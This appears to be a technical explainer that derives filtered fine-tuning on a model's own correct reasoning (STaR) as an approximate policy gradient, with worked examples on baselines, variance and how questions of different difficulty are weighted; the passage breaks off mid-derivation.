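# Fine-tuning language models on their own correct reasoning as an approximate policy gradient

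## How a language model is trained on its own reasoning

Filtered fine-tuning trains a language model on reasoning it wrote itself. The model attempts a set of questions with known answers, writing out its steps before each answer. A program discards the attempts that end in a wrong answer, and the model then trains on the rest. Researchers also call the method rejection-sampling fine-tuning, or RFT. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) presents an early and much-cited version, the Self-Taught Reasoner.

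The method looks like imitation, since the model learns to copy its own correct reasoning. Zelikman and colleagues noted in one paragraph that it also resembles a policy gradient, the basic update rule of reinforcement learning, in which a system acts, receives a score and adjusts itself to score higher. If the resemblance holds, the method pushes up the expected number of correct answers, and each departure from a true policy gradient should make training worse by an amount that can be calculated or measured. Judging this claim requires some background on how language models produce text and how they learn.

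### Probabilities, sampling and fine-tuning

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given all the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. The probability of a whole text is the product of these one-token probabilities. For a question x and a text of n tokens, w₁ to wₙ:

p(w₁ … wₙ | x) = p(w₁ | x) × p(w₂ | x, w₁) × … × p(wₙ | x, w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

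The vertical bar means "given". Suppose the text consists of reasoning followed by an answer. The reasoning is the rationale, r, which many papers call a chain of thought. The model's answer is ŷ, and the reference answer in the dataset is y. By the same rule, the probability of the text is p(r, ŷ | x) = p(r | x) × p(ŷ | x, r). The second factor depends on r, so a different rationale can lead the same model to a different answer.

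To generate text, a program picks the next token, appends it and runs the model again on the longer text. One way to pick is sampling, which draws the token at random according to the model's probabilities. A setting called temperature, T, first sharpens or flattens those probabilities by raising each to the power 1/T and rescaling them to add up to 1. For example, if a model gives "24" a probability of 0.6, "23" a probability of 0.3 and "26" a probability of 0.1 after "half of 48 is", the program uses these probabilities unchanged at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5 they become roughly 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and at temperature 2 roughly 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. As the temperature falls towards zero, the probability of the top token approaches 1. Greedy decoding is this limiting case, in which the program always picks the most probable token, so the same question produces the same text every time.

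The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, billions of numbers that are set during pretraining, when the model is trained to predict the next token across a huge body of text. A pretrained model can do some tasks if the prompt shows it how. In few-shot prompting, the user puts a handful of worked examples before the question, and the model tends to continue in the same style. This changes the input but not the parameters.

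Supervised fine-tuning changes the model's parameters by continuing its training on a smaller set of chosen examples, each pairing a prompt with a target text. The training program computes the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the target, finds the gradient (the direction in parameter space that raises this number fastest) and moves the parameters a small step in that direction. It repeats this over many batches of examples, often passing through the whole set several times. *Select and Improve* (2026) defines the quantity being maximized as the sum of these log-probabilities over the dataset. The procedure is the same whether the target texts were written by a person, another model or the model being trained.

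### Policies and rewards

In reinforcement learning, a policy gives each possible action a probability in each situation, or state. A language model fits this definition. In *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026), the state is the sequence of tokens so far, the action is the next token, and the only effect of an action is to append that token. One can also treat the whole text as a single action with probability p(r, ŷ | x). The two descriptions agree because the log-probability of a text is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens.

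A reward is a number that scores the outcome. For questions with known answers, the simplest is the indicator reward, which is 1 if ŷ matches y and 0 otherwise. A short program can assign it. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) had its model put the final answer to a mathematics problem in a fixed format, such as a box, so that a rule could check it. It also ran programs written by the model against test cases. The reward depends only on the answer, so the reasoning can take any form.

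The expected reward is the average reward over all the texts the model might write, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose, for example, that the model has only three possible rationales for question A. It writes r1 with probability 0.5 and then gets the answer wrong. It writes r2 with probability 0.3 and r3 with probability 0.2, and both lead to the right answer. The expected reward is 0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.5. With an indicator reward, this is the probability that one sampled attempt succeeds, which is the question's pass rate, p.

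Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning have different objectives, even when they adjust the same parameters. Fine-tuning makes a fixed set of texts more probable, while reinforcement learning raises the average score of the text the model writes. That text changes as the model learns, so the training data changes too. Filtered fine-tuning uses the same training step as ordinary fine-tuning, but its data comes from the model's own writing, as in reinforcement learning.

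### The STaR loop

Zelikman and colleagues had many datasets of questions and answers to draw on, but few that also contained good reasoning, which people had to write by hand. Their training loop needs a pretrained model M, a large set of questions x with reference answers y, and about ten examples with rationales.

1. Make a copy of M and call it M₀. This copy writes the first round of rationales.
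2. Put the worked examples in front of each question and have the current model write one rationale and one answer.
3. Compare each answer with the reference answer. Keep the question, rationale and answer where the two match, and throw the rest away.
4. Fine-tune M on what remains. The result is M₁.
5. Go back to step 2 with M₁ as the writer, and continue until accuracy stops improving.

One of the paper's examples shows how the training set can grow. A multiple-choice question asks where John would have to go to eat at an Indian restaurant on top of the Space Needle. The model at first chose a wrong option, so the filter left the question out. After some training, it wrote that the Space Needle is a landmark in Seattle and chose Seattle. An attempt like this passes the filter, and its full text, including the reasoning, becomes a training target for the next round. Nobody checks the reasoning,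 so the method assumes that rationales that end in right answers are, on the whole, better than those that end in wrong ones.

In step 4, every round of training starts again from the original M, and the previous round's model only supplies the rationales. M₅, for example, is the pretrained model after one round of fine-tuning on rationales from M₄; it does not inherit M₄'s parameters. Each round also builds a new training set. Zelikman and colleagues said they restarted from M to avoid overfitting, because a model trained continually on its own output may fit those particular texts too closely.

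If the model never answers a question correctly, the loop never adds that question to the training set. For such questions the paper adds a second pass, called rationalization, in which the model sees the right answer as a hint and writes a rationale for it. The results below come from the loop without that pass.

### Results in 2022

The experiments used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters whose weights and fine-tuning code were public. The first round took 40 gradient steps, and each later round took 20% more than the one before. On the harder of the two main datasets, the number of steps per round reached 7,912 in the thirtieth round, and Zelikman and colleagues capped it there to limit the total amount of training.

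CommonsenseQA is a set of five-way multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, with 9,741 for training. GSM8K is a set of school math word problems that each take two to eight calculation steps, with 7,473 for training and 1,319 for testing. The baselines are GPT-J prompted with a few worked examples and GPT-J fine-tuned on the answers without any reasoning.

| GPT-J, accuracy in % | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
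|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompt, answer only | 20.9 | 3.0 |
| Few-shot prompt, with reasoning | 36.6 | 3.1 |
| Fine-tuning on answers only | 60.0 | 5.8 |
| STaR without hints | 68.8 | 10.1 |
| Share of training questions STaR used | 69.7 | 25.0 |

On CommonsenseQA, the loop reached 68.8% accuracy, compared with 60.0% for fine-tuning on answers alone, although the filter had removed three in ten of the training questions. A fine-tuned GPT-3, a model about 30 times larger, scored only about four points higher, at 73.0%. Part of the gain depended on keeping the worked examples in front of each question during fine-tuning as well as during sampling. When Zelikman and colleagues left them out of the fine-tuning, accuracy fell to 60.9%.

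On GSM8K, the model solved about 133 test problems instead of about 77, which is nearly double but from a very low start. The growth of the training set is more telling. A model that solves 3.1% of problems would supply about 230 usable rationales in the first round, if it does as well on the training problems as on the test. By the end, rationales for a quarter of the training problems, or nearly 1,900, passed the filter, so most of the training data came from the model's own improvement. Yet the final model solved only 10.1% of the test problems, which suggests that much of its success on the training problems did not carry over to new ones. CommonsenseQA shows no such gap between training and test performance.

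On a third task, adding two numbers of up to five digits, the model generally did badly on sums of a given length until it had become good at sums one digit shorter. It first produced correct rationales for easy questions, and training on these let it solve harder ones. The method requires a model that can already solve some problems, and the smaller, older GPT-2 could not begin to improve even on arithmetic. Zelikman and colleagues also had 20 crowdworkers rank rationales for CommonsenseQA questions that the model had answered correctly both before and after training. The workers were 30% more likely to rank the later rationale above the earlier one, so training appears to have improved the explanations somewhat even where the answer stayed the same.

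These scores are now out of date. The larger base model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gets 92.6% on GSM8K with eight worked examples in its prompt, before any fine-tuning for reasoning.

### Filtered fine-tuning in 2025 and 2026

Laboratories now get much of their improvement in reasoning from reinforcement learning proper, most often with an algorithm called GRPO. Chaudhry (2026) explains in *Is it RL or Data?* that GRPO samples several attempts at each question and scores each attempt relative to the others in its group, so the model learns from failures as well as successes. Laboratories still use filtered fine-tuning, but usually as a stage alongside reinforcement learning. To make its R1 model, DeepSeek-AI first ran reinforcement learning, then sampled several attempts per question from the resulting model and kept only the correct ones, about 600,000. It added some 200,000 examples of other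 kinds, such as writing and translation, fine-tuned its original base model on the whole set, and finished with more reinforcement learning. Alibaba's larger Qwen 3 models and Xiaomi's MiMo 7B followed the same general recipe, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

The pipeline in *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), for a model that controls physical agents such as robots, has the same structure. Between two stages of reinforcement learning, the developers sampled four attempts per question and filtered them for correct answers, sound reasoning as judged by another model, and agreement among the attempts. This left about a million examples. They too fine-tuned the original pretrained model, because the model's outputs had become less varied during reinforcement learning and they did not want to carry that over. Both pipelines thus use reinforcement learning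 to find good reasoning, then restart from the pretrained model, as in STaR's fourth step, and fine-tune it on the filtered reasoning.

Other recent recipes differ more from STaR. For *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA applied rejection sampling to programming solutions from a different model, GPT-OSS-120B, and fine-tuned on the accepted solutions before reinforcement learning. This is filtered fine-tuning, but the policy-gradient interpretation fits it poorly because the samples do not come from the model being trained. For *DeepSeek-V4*, the developers trained specialist models by fine-tuning and then GRPO. They combined these by on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes the text and learns to match its teachers' token probabilities. In September 2026, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* described fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning and distillation as the standard paradigm.

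### The claim about policy gradients

A policy-gradient method estimates which small change to the parameters would raise the expected reward fastest. It samples texts from the model and, for each text, computes the direction of parameter change that would make it more probable. It then multiplies each direction by the text's reward and averages the results. Texts with a high reward therefore get more weight in the update, and texts with a reward of zero add nothing to it.

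With an indicator reward, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the policy gradient closely resembles STaR. Texts with wrong answers add nothing to the average, just as STaR's filter removes them from the training set. The remaining texts contribute the direction that makes them more probable, which is also the direction fine-tuning follows. Zelikman and colleagues concluded that STaR approximates a policy gradient on the total expected number of right answers across the dataset.

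The STaR paper names two approximations. First, STaR decodes greedily, whereas the policy gradient calls for random samples. This lowers the variance of the estimate (how much it would change from one set of samples to another), but the paper acknowledges that it may bias which rationales the model explores. Second, STaR takes many gradient steps on one batch of rationales, although after the first step the model is no longer the one that wrote them. The paper notes that some established policy-gradient algorithms reuse data in a similar way. It gives no derivation or experiment to show how large the error from either approximation is, and it leaves a closer study of the link between STaR and policy gradients to future work. It does not list the restart from M as an approximation, although a policy-gradient method would normally take its next step from the current model.

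## The rationale as a hidden variable and the gradient of expected reward

Zelikman and colleagues reached their conclusion about policy gradients in two equations. This section fills in the steps around them to show when a fine-tuning step on correct samples exactly equals a policy gradient step. The derivation begins with the probability that the model answers a question correctly.

### Summing over rationales

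Statisticians would call the rationale a latent variable, or hidden variable, because it plays a part in producing the answer but does not appear in the training data. With the rationale r as the hidden variable, the probability of the right answer y to a question x is

p(y | x) = Σᵣ p(r | x) × p(y | x, r)

The symbol Σᵣ means a sum over every rationale the model could write. Each rationale contributes the probability that the model writes it, multiplied by the probability that the model then gives the right answer. Suppose a model can write only two rationales for a question. It writes a careful one with probability 0.6, after which it answers correctly 90% of the time. It writes a careless one with probability 0.4, after which it answers correctly 20% of the time. The sum is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62, which is the marginal probability of the right answer, meaning its probability averaged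 over all the rationales.

A real model can generate far too many rationales for anyone to compute the sum. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000¹⁰⁰ possible texts of 100 tokens, or about 10⁴⁷⁰. Nearly all of them are gibberish that the model would almost never write, but the sensible ones are still too many to list, because the solution to even a simple problem can be worded in so many ways.

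Sampling solves part of this problem by estimating the marginal probability. If a model answers a question correctly in 31 of 50 attempts, the estimate is 0.62. Training, however, needs the gradient of this probability, which the count of correct answers does not provide. Ordinary training follows a smooth chain of calculations from the parameters to the output, and the random choice of a token breaks that chain. After a tiny change to the parameters, the same random draw usually produces the same text, but occasionally produces a completely different one. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this break as the reason researchers use reinforcement learning for such problems instead of directly maximizing the probability of the right answer.

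The formula becomes simpler if the rationale includes the final answer. In *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*, Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023) read the model's answer off the end of the rationale, such as "The answer is (a)". This makes p(y | x, r) equal to 1 for a rationale that ends in the right answer and 0 for any other. Phan and colleagues consider this appropriate for question answering because a good rationale should leave no doubt about the answer. The marginal probability is then the total probability of the rationales that end in the right answer. For question A, where r2 and r3 end in the right answer, it is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5.

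### Expected reward and marginal probability

That 0.5 is also question A's expected reward. If R(r) is the indicator reward for a rationale r, the expected reward is Σᵣ p(r | x) × R(r). Since R(r) equals p(y | x, r) for every rationale, this sum is the same as Σᵣ p(r | x) × p(y | x, r). The two sums also agree if the model samples its answer separately after the rationale, because the average reward following a given rationale is then p(y | x, r). In the example with the careful and careless rationales, the expected reward is likewise 0.62.

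In *From Language to Programs*, Guu, Pasupat and colleagues (2017) stated this equality for semantic parsing, the task of translating ordinary language into a computer program. In one domain, the system might read an instruction to move the man with the yellow hat next to the woman in blue, and it had to write a short program that did so. The training data gave the positions before and after the move but not the program, so the program was the hidden variable. This domain allowed more than 10¹⁵ well-formed programs, which would take over thirty years to run at a million per second.

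The two established ways to train such a system were reinforcement learning, which maximizes the expected reward, and maximum marginal likelihood, which maximizes the probability of the observed result, summed over programs. Guu and colleagues pointed out that these quantities are the same for a single example. The methods differ only in that reinforcement learning adds the probabilities across examples, while maximum marginal likelihood multiplies them. Pass rates of 0.5 and 0.5 on two questions have the same sum as 0.9 and 0.1, but the first pair has a product of 0.25 and the second 0.09. Multiplying therefore favors the even split and gives hard questions more influence over training.

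The gradients of both objectives raise the log-probability of every program that earns a reward, but with different weights. Under expected reward, a program's weight is its probability. Maximum marginal likelihood divides that probability by the total probability of all successful programs for the example, so the weights for each example add up to 1. If an example has a single successful program, with probability 0.001, the program's weight is 0.001 under expected reward and 1 under marginal likelihood.

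Guu and colleagues compared these weights on three domains with about 3,700 training examples each. The table shows the percentage of test examples for which the system reached the right final state after five instructions. In the first two rows, the system found programs with a randomized beam search, which builds many programs at once, keeping a limited number of partial ones at each step. These rows are medians of five runs, while the REINFORCE row is from the run that did best on validation data.

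| Training method | Alchemy | Tangrams | Scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected-reward weights, beam search | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Marginal-likelihood weights, beam search | 48.3 | 34.3 | 33.5 |
| REINFORCE, sampling with extra random choices | 44.6 | 37.3 | 33.9 |

The expected-reward weights failed almost completely with beam search. REINFORCE, a policy-gradient method that also aims at expected reward, did about as well as marginal likelihood, but it made no progress until Guu and colleagues added random choices to its sampling. They say the added randomness greatly skews the gradient estimate and makes the weights more even. The results therefore do not cleanly compare the two objectives, but they show how badly expected reward can work when successful programs are very improbable, as they were for these models, which started from random parameters. Pretraining gives a language model a better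 start, but it can still be a poor one, as GPT-J's 3.1% on GSM8K shows.

### From hidden programs to hidden reasoning

Misra, Chang and colleagues (2018) extended the comparison in *Policy Shaping and Generalized Update Equations for Semantic Parsing from Denotations*. They trained a system to answer questions about tables by writing database queries, and showed that marginal likelihood, REINFORCE and several other methods are special cases of one update rule. The rule raises the scores of chosen queries and lowers the scores of competing ones. The methods differ in which queries are chosen, how much weight each gets and which queries are treated as competitors. By varying these choices and improving the search for queries, they beat the previous best system by 5 percentage points.

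Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Interpretable Natural Language Understanding with Explanations as Latent Variables*, replaced the hidden program with an explanation in ordinary English. An explanation might be that a restaurant review is positive because the word "wonderful" comes shortly before "food". People had written only 203 explanations for a dataset with 7,016 training examples, and 139 for one with 68,006. Zhou and colleagues trained one model to generate explanations for labeled examples and another to predict labels with the help of explanations. Training alternated between the two, so that each improved the other's data.

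When their system did not know the label, it often generated irrelevant or misleading explanations, so at test time it looked up the explanations of similar sentences instead. STaR does not need this lookup because a single language model writes the rationale and then the answer, in both training and testing. Zelikman and colleagues cited Zhou and colleagues for the latent-variable view of rationales. They then put an indicator reward on the model's answer, as Guu and colleagues had done for programs, and took the gradient of the expected reward.

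### Deriving the gradient

Write J for the expected reward on one question:

J = Σᵣ p(r | x) × R(r)

The goal is the gradient of J with respect to the model's parameters, written ∇J. Changing the parameters changes the probability of each rationale but not its reward, since a rationale that ends in the right answer does so whichever model wrote it. The gradient therefore acts only on the probabilities:

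∇J = Σᵣ R(r) × ∇p(r | x)

This is still a sum over all rationales, and sampling cannot yet estimate it. When a model samples rationales, each one turns up in proportion to its probability, so sampling estimates sums in which every term has p(r | x) as a factor. That factor has disappeared. A rule from calculus brings it back: the gradient of a logarithm is the gradient of the original quantity divided by the quantity itself. Applied to p(r | x), the rule is

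∇log p(r | x) = ∇p(r | x) / p(r | x)

Multiplying both sides by p(r | x) gives ∇p(r | x) = p(r | x) × ∇log p(r | x). Substituting this into the sum gives

∇J = Σᵣ p(r | x) × R(r) × ∇log p(r | x)

The gradient is now an average over sampled rationales. The quantity to average is the reward times ∇log p(r | x), which statisticians call the score function. It is the direction in parameter space that makes the sampled text more probable. With N samples r₁ to r_N, the estimate is

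(1/N) × [R(r₁) × ∇log p(r₁ | x) + … + R(r_N) × ∇log p(r_N | x)]

The estimate is unbiased, meaning its average over all possible sets of samples is exactly ∇J, although the estimate from any one set may differ. For a dataset, the gradient is the sum of ∇J over its questions.

This is the log-derivative estimator, commonly called REINFORCE. Williams (1992) introduced the name in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* and proved the result for networks whose units choose their outputs at random. Williams also proved it for a network that acts over several time steps and receives a single reward at the end, in which case the update multiplies that reward by the sum of the score functions from all the steps. A language model that writes one token at a time and gets its reward after the last one fits this description.

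Treating the whole text as a single action gives the same result. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) recommends this simpler view for language models because the reward applies only to complete texts. Either way, every token in a text gets the same reward, so when a rationale reaches the right answer despite a mistaken step, that step gets as much credit as a sound one.

### The same step from filtered fine-tuning

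Each fine-tuning step on a target text r moves the parameters along ∇log p(r | x), the score function that also appears in the policy gradient. A sample with a correct answer has reward 1, so it adds this term to both gradients. A sample with a wrong answer has reward 0 and adds nothing to the policy gradient, so filtering it out leaves the sum unchanged.

The two calculations differ only in that REINFORCE divides the sum by the number of samples, N, while fine-tuning divides it by the number of samples it keeps, K. If fine-tuning keeps 5 of 10 samples, its gradient is twice as long but points in the same direction, and halving its learning rate makes the two steps identical. This equivalence requires a single K for the whole batch. If the training program instead averages over the kept samples for each question separately, it multiplies each question's gradient by a different number. Davis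 and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that the resulting objective is close to the logarithm of the pass rate.

Davis and Recht observe that most reinforcement learning on language models looks like supervised learning, except that the model being trained generates the outputs. Because of this exception, the two objectives differ, and their gradients match only at the parameters that produced the samples.

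### A worked example

Question A is small enough that the result can be checked by hand. Suppose the model's only parameters are three numbers called logits, one for each rationale. The model converts them to probabilities with an operation called softmax, which raises the constant e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total. A language model uses the same operation to choose among tokens. Here the logits give r1, r2 and r3 probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

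With softmax, the score function's entry for the sampled rationale is 1 minus that rationale's probability, and the entry for each other rationale is the negative of its probability. Sampling r2, for example, gives (−0.5, 0.7, −0.2), so a step in this direction raises the logit of r2 and lowers the other two.

| Sampled rationale | Probability | Reward | Score function | Reward × score function |
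|---|---|---|---|---|
| r1 | 0.5 | 0 | (0.5, −0.3, −0.2) | (0, 0, 0) |
| r2 | 0.3 | 1 | (−0.5, 0.7, −0.2) | (−0.5, 0.7, −0.2) |
| r3 | 0.2 | 1 | (−0.5, −0.3, 0.8) | (−0.5, −0.3, 0.8) |
| Average, weighted by probability | | 0.5 | (0, 0, 0) | (−0.25, 0.15, 0.10) |

The average in the last column is the true gradient. We can check this without sampling, because the derivative of the pass rate with respect to a rationale's logit is the rationale's probability times its reward minus the pass rate, or 0.5 × (0 − 0.5) = −0.25 for r1, 0.3 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.15 for r2, and 0.2 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.10 for r3. Adding these numbers to the logits raises the pass rate from 0.50 to about 0.59.

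Suppose the model writes ten samples in exact proportion to its probabilities: five of r1, three of r2 and two of r3. The filter removes the five copies of r1. The score functions of the other five samples add up to (−2.5, 1.5, 1.0). Dividing this sum by all ten samples gives the policy gradient, (−0.25, 0.15, 0.10), and dividing it by the five samples kept gives the fine-tuning gradient, (−0.5, 0.3, 0.2).

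A single sample is much less reliable than this average. If the model writes r2, the update lowers the logit of r3, although r3 is also right. If it writes r1, there is no update. The total variance is the average squared distance between the one-sample estimate and the true gradient. It equals the average squared length of the estimates minus the squared length of the true gradient. The squared lengths for r2 and r3 are 0.78 and 0.98, so the average is 0.3 × 0.78 + 0.2 × 0.98 = 0.43. The squared length of the true gradient is 0.095, which leaves a variance of 0.335. The typical error is the square root of this, about 0.58, while the gradient has a length of only 0.31.

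### Baselines

Averaging over more samples reduces the variance, but each sample costs computing time. A cheaper remedy is to subtract a fixed number b, called a baseline, from every reward before multiplying it by the score function. With b = 0.5, a right answer to question A counts as +0.5 and a wrong one as −0.5. The possible estimates become:

- (−0.25, 0.15, 0.10) for r1
- (−0.25, 0.35, −0.10) for r2
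- (−0.25, −0.15, 0.40) for r3

The three estimates still average (−0.25, 0.15, 0.10), but their variance falls from 0.335 to 0.06. All three now have the same component for the logit of r1, and a sample of r1, which previously gave an estimate of zero, gives the exact gradient. Without a baseline, it would take between five and six samples to bring the variance this low.

The mean stays the same because the score function has a mean of zero, as the table shows for question A. The proof for any model uses the calculus rule from the derivation in reverse:

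Σᵣ p(r | x) × ∇log p(r | x) = Σᵣ ∇p(r | x) = ∇ Σᵣ p(r | x) = ∇1 = 0

The probabilities of all rationales add up to 1 whatever the parameters are, so the gradient of their sum is zero. Subtracting b from every reward therefore subtracts b × 0 from the average gradient estimate, which leaves it unchanged. The proof requires b to be the same for every rationale, so b may depend on the question but not on the text the model has just sampled. If b were the sample's own reward, for instance, the difference would always be zero and the model would learn nothing. Williams imposed the same condition in 1992.

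The pass rate is a natural baseline but not the best possible one, as Williams noted. For question A, the variance is lowest, at 0.037, when the baseline is about 0.69. Williams reported that simulations by Peter Dayan had found only a slight gain in speed from using the best baseline instead of the average reward, and that the best baseline is harder to estimate.

Filtered fine-tuning has a baseline of zero, which matters most for questions the model has already mastered. If all three of question A's rationales were right, the pass rate would be 1 and could not rise, so the true gradient would be zero. Fine-tuning would still make whichever rationale the model sampled more probable, and these updates would be pure noise, with a variance of 0.62. A baseline of 1 would make every update zero. Phan and colleagues use this effect in their training method, where a similar subtraction drives the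 variance toward zero as the model approaches perfect accuracy on the training questions.

In practice the program has to estimate the pass rate. If the model answers each question several times, the baseline for each attempt can be the average reward of the other attempts at that question. Kool, van Hoof and Welling (2019) proposed this leave-one-out baseline in *Buy 4 REINFORCE Samples, Get a Baseline for Free!* and tested it on a model that plans short routes through a set of cities. The baseline does not depend on the attempt it is applied to, so the gradient estimate stays unbiased.

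Suppose four attempts at question A produce r1, r2, r1 and r3, with rewards 0, 1, 0 and 1. For each right answer, the other three rewards average 1/3, so the attempt's weight is 1 − 1/3 = 2/3. For each wrong answer, the others average 2/3, so the weight is 0 − 2/3 = −2/3. Subtracting the average of all four rewards would instead give weights of 1/2 and −1/2, which would shrink the whole estimate by a quarter but leave its direction unchanged.

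Estimating the baseline from so few attempts adds some noise. For four attempts at question A, the total variance is 0.084 without a baseline, 0.036 with the leave-one-out baseline and 0.015 with the exact pass rate. The leave-one-out baseline therefore gets much of the benefit without a second model to predict the reward. *Gradient Estimation with Discrete Stein Operators* (2022) also describes the method's performance as very strong outside language models, in training models with discrete latent variables.

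Phan and colleagues had only one new attempt per question in each step, so they averaged over the other questions in the batch. This assumes that the questions are about equally hard, which is rarely true. They also tried a running average for each question, but it worked no better.

It is less clear how much the variance matters for large language models. Ahmadian and colleagues trained models of up to 7 billion parameters with rewards from a model of human preferences. The unbiased estimator they tested had the highest variance, yet it earned more reward than several that accept some bias to reduce variance. They argue that the variance stays manageable because a pretrained model concentrates its probability on a few likely tokens. Even so, REINFORCE with a leave-one-out baseline beat RAFT, a form of filtered fine-tuning, on every dataset and model they tried. RAFT in that comparison kept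 only the highest-scoring of several attempts, so the result reflects the discarded samples as well as the missing baseline.

### Conditions for an exact match

A fine-tuning step on filtered samples is an exact REINFORCE step, up to its length, under three conditions:

1. **The current model writes the samples at temperature 1.** In the derivation, each rationale counts in proportion to its probability under the model whose gradient is being estimated. Any other temperature, or any other model, produces rationales in different proportions. STaR decodes greedily, and because it restarts from the original model M, the model that writes the samples is the model in training only in the first round.
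2. **The program takes one step per batch of samples.** After that step, the old samples no longer occur in the right proportions. STaR takes many steps on each batch.
3. **Every surviving sample counts equally and keeps its prompt.** The score function is the gradient of the text's full log-probability, summed over its tokens, given the prompt that the model saw when it wrote the text. Averaging over the tokens of each text would give long rationales too little weight. Removing the worked examples from the prompt before fine-tuning would give the gradient for a different question x. STaR meets the prompt condition in its main experiments.

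## How easy and hard questions are weighted

A fine-tuning step that meets all three conditions follows the gradient of the expected reward, which is the sum of the pass rates of the questions in the dataset. Under this objective, harder questions have less influence on training. The main alternative, marginal likelihood, gives hard questions more influence because it multiplies the pass rates, which amounts to adding their logarithms. Filtered fine-tuning can follow either gradient, depending on how the training program averages the correct samples.

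### Why expected reward neglects hard questions

The calculus rule from the derivation also applies to the pass rate p as a whole:

∇p = p × ∇log p

For a single question with pass rate p, the gradient of expected reward is ∇log p multiplied by p. The two gradients point in the same direction, and a change of learning rate can offset the factor p. In a batch, each question has its own p, so no single learning rate can offset them all. For example, the gradient of expected reward weights ∇log p by 0.9 for a question with a pass rate of 0.9, but by only 0.01 for a question with a pass rate of 0.01.

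Keeping only correct samples weights each question by how often the model answers it correctly. Every correct sample counts equally, but if the model answers an easy question correctly in about 90 of 100 attempts and a hard one in about 1 of 100, the hard question contributes very little to the sum.

Phan and colleagues used this equation to argue that a model trained with STaR may "give up" on hard questions it cannot yet solve, because those questions contribute so little to the update. They trained Google's PaLM 2-M on GSM8K with STaR and with their own method, TRICE, which seeks to maximize the logarithm of the pass rate. By the end of training, STaR had correct rationales for 80.2% of the training questions and TRICE for about 99%. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 27 difficult reasoning tasks, the figures were 91.6% for STaR and about 99% for TRICE.

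These gaps cannot be due to the weighting alone, because STaR also decodes greedily and trains for many steps on one set of rationales, while TRICE samples new rationales at every step. Phan and colleagues found that the model trained with STaR practically memorized its set.

### The gradient of the logarithm

Dividing the policy gradient by p gives the gradient of the logarithm:

∇log p = ∇p / p = Σᵣ [p(r | x) × R(r) / p] × ∇log p(r | x)

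The factors in square brackets are the same weights that marginal likelihood gave to programs in Guu and colleagues' work. Together they form the posterior p(r | x, y), the distribution of rationales given that the answer is right. The gradient of log p is therefore the score function averaged over successful samples only.

For question A, this average is the fine-tuning gradient from the earlier worked example, (−0.5, 0.3, 0.2). It is twice the policy gradient because the pass rate is 0.5.

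Question B has a pass rate of 0.8. The model writes r1 with probability 0.5 and r2 with probability 0.3, both leading to the right answer, and r3 with probability 0.2, leading to a wrong one. The policy gradient is (0.10, 0.06, −0.16). Dividing it by the pass rate gives the gradient of the log pass rate, (0.125, 0.075, −0.2), which is only 1.25 times as large.

### How the averaging decides the objective

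Suppose the model attempts each of these two questions ten times, and the samples again match its probabilities exactly. It gets five right answers to question A and eight to question B. The training program can average the 13 successful samples in two ways.

- **Over the whole pool.** The program adds up all 13 score functions and divides by 13. Question A supplies five of the texts and question B eight, so the sum is 5 × ∇log p for A plus 8 × ∇log p for B. This is ten times the sum of the two policy gradients, so the step climbs expected reward.
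- **Within each question first.** The program averages A's five score functions, averages B's eight, and adds the results. Each question contributes its own ∇log p at full length, so the step climbs the logarithm.

The difference grows with the gap in difficulty. If a model attempts two questions 100 times each, with pass rates of 0.01 and 0.9, the harder question supplies about one of the 91 texts in the pool. It accounts for half of the update if the program instead averages within each question.

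Keeping one correct attempt per question, chosen at random, has the same expected effect as averaging over all the correct attempts at that question, because each is a draw from the same distribution. A cap on the number of examples per question changes the objective, even when it is meant only to keep the dataset tidy. In STaR, the model attempts each question only once per round, so there is nothing to average. If that attempt were a random sample, the question would enter the training set with probability p, the model's chance of answering it correctly, and the training step would follow the gradient of expected reward.

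The match with the logarithm is exact only if every question has at least one correct sample. Davis and Recht worked out what happens when the program makes N attempts, averages over the correct ones and skips the question if there are none. Up to a constant, the objective is then

log p + (1 − p)ᴺ⁺¹ / (N + 1) + (1 − p)ᴺ⁺² / (N + 2) + …

The extra terms shrink towards zero as N grows, but slowly if p is small. To follow the gradient of log p exactly, the program can keep sampling until it has a fixed number of correct answers. This takes 1/p attempts per correct answer on average, or 100 attempts at a pass rate of 0.01.

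Davis and Recht placed these methods in a larger family. Each one climbs some increasing function of the pass rate, averaged over questions, and the weights on the samples determine the function. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Subtracting the average works as a baseline, so it does not change the objective. Dividing by the standard deviation does. For an indicator reward, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), so the average update is

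∇p / √(p(1 − p))

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so it follows the gradient of 2 × arcsin(√p), where p is the pass rate and arcsin gives the angle whose sine is a given number. Dividing by the variance, p(1 − p), would instead give an objective close to the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)). Davis and Recht also showed how to start from a chosen smooth function and work out the sample weights that approximate it.

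### The logarithm as a series of pass@k terms

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* presents MaxRL, a training method based on averaging within each question. Its analysis uses pass@k, the probability that at least one of k independent attempts is right. For a question with pass rate p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. If p is 0.01, pass@1 is 0.01 and pass@100 is about 0.63.

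The standard series for the logarithm contains the same failure probabilities:

log p = −[(1 − p) + (1 − p)² / 2 + (1 − p)³ / 3 + …]

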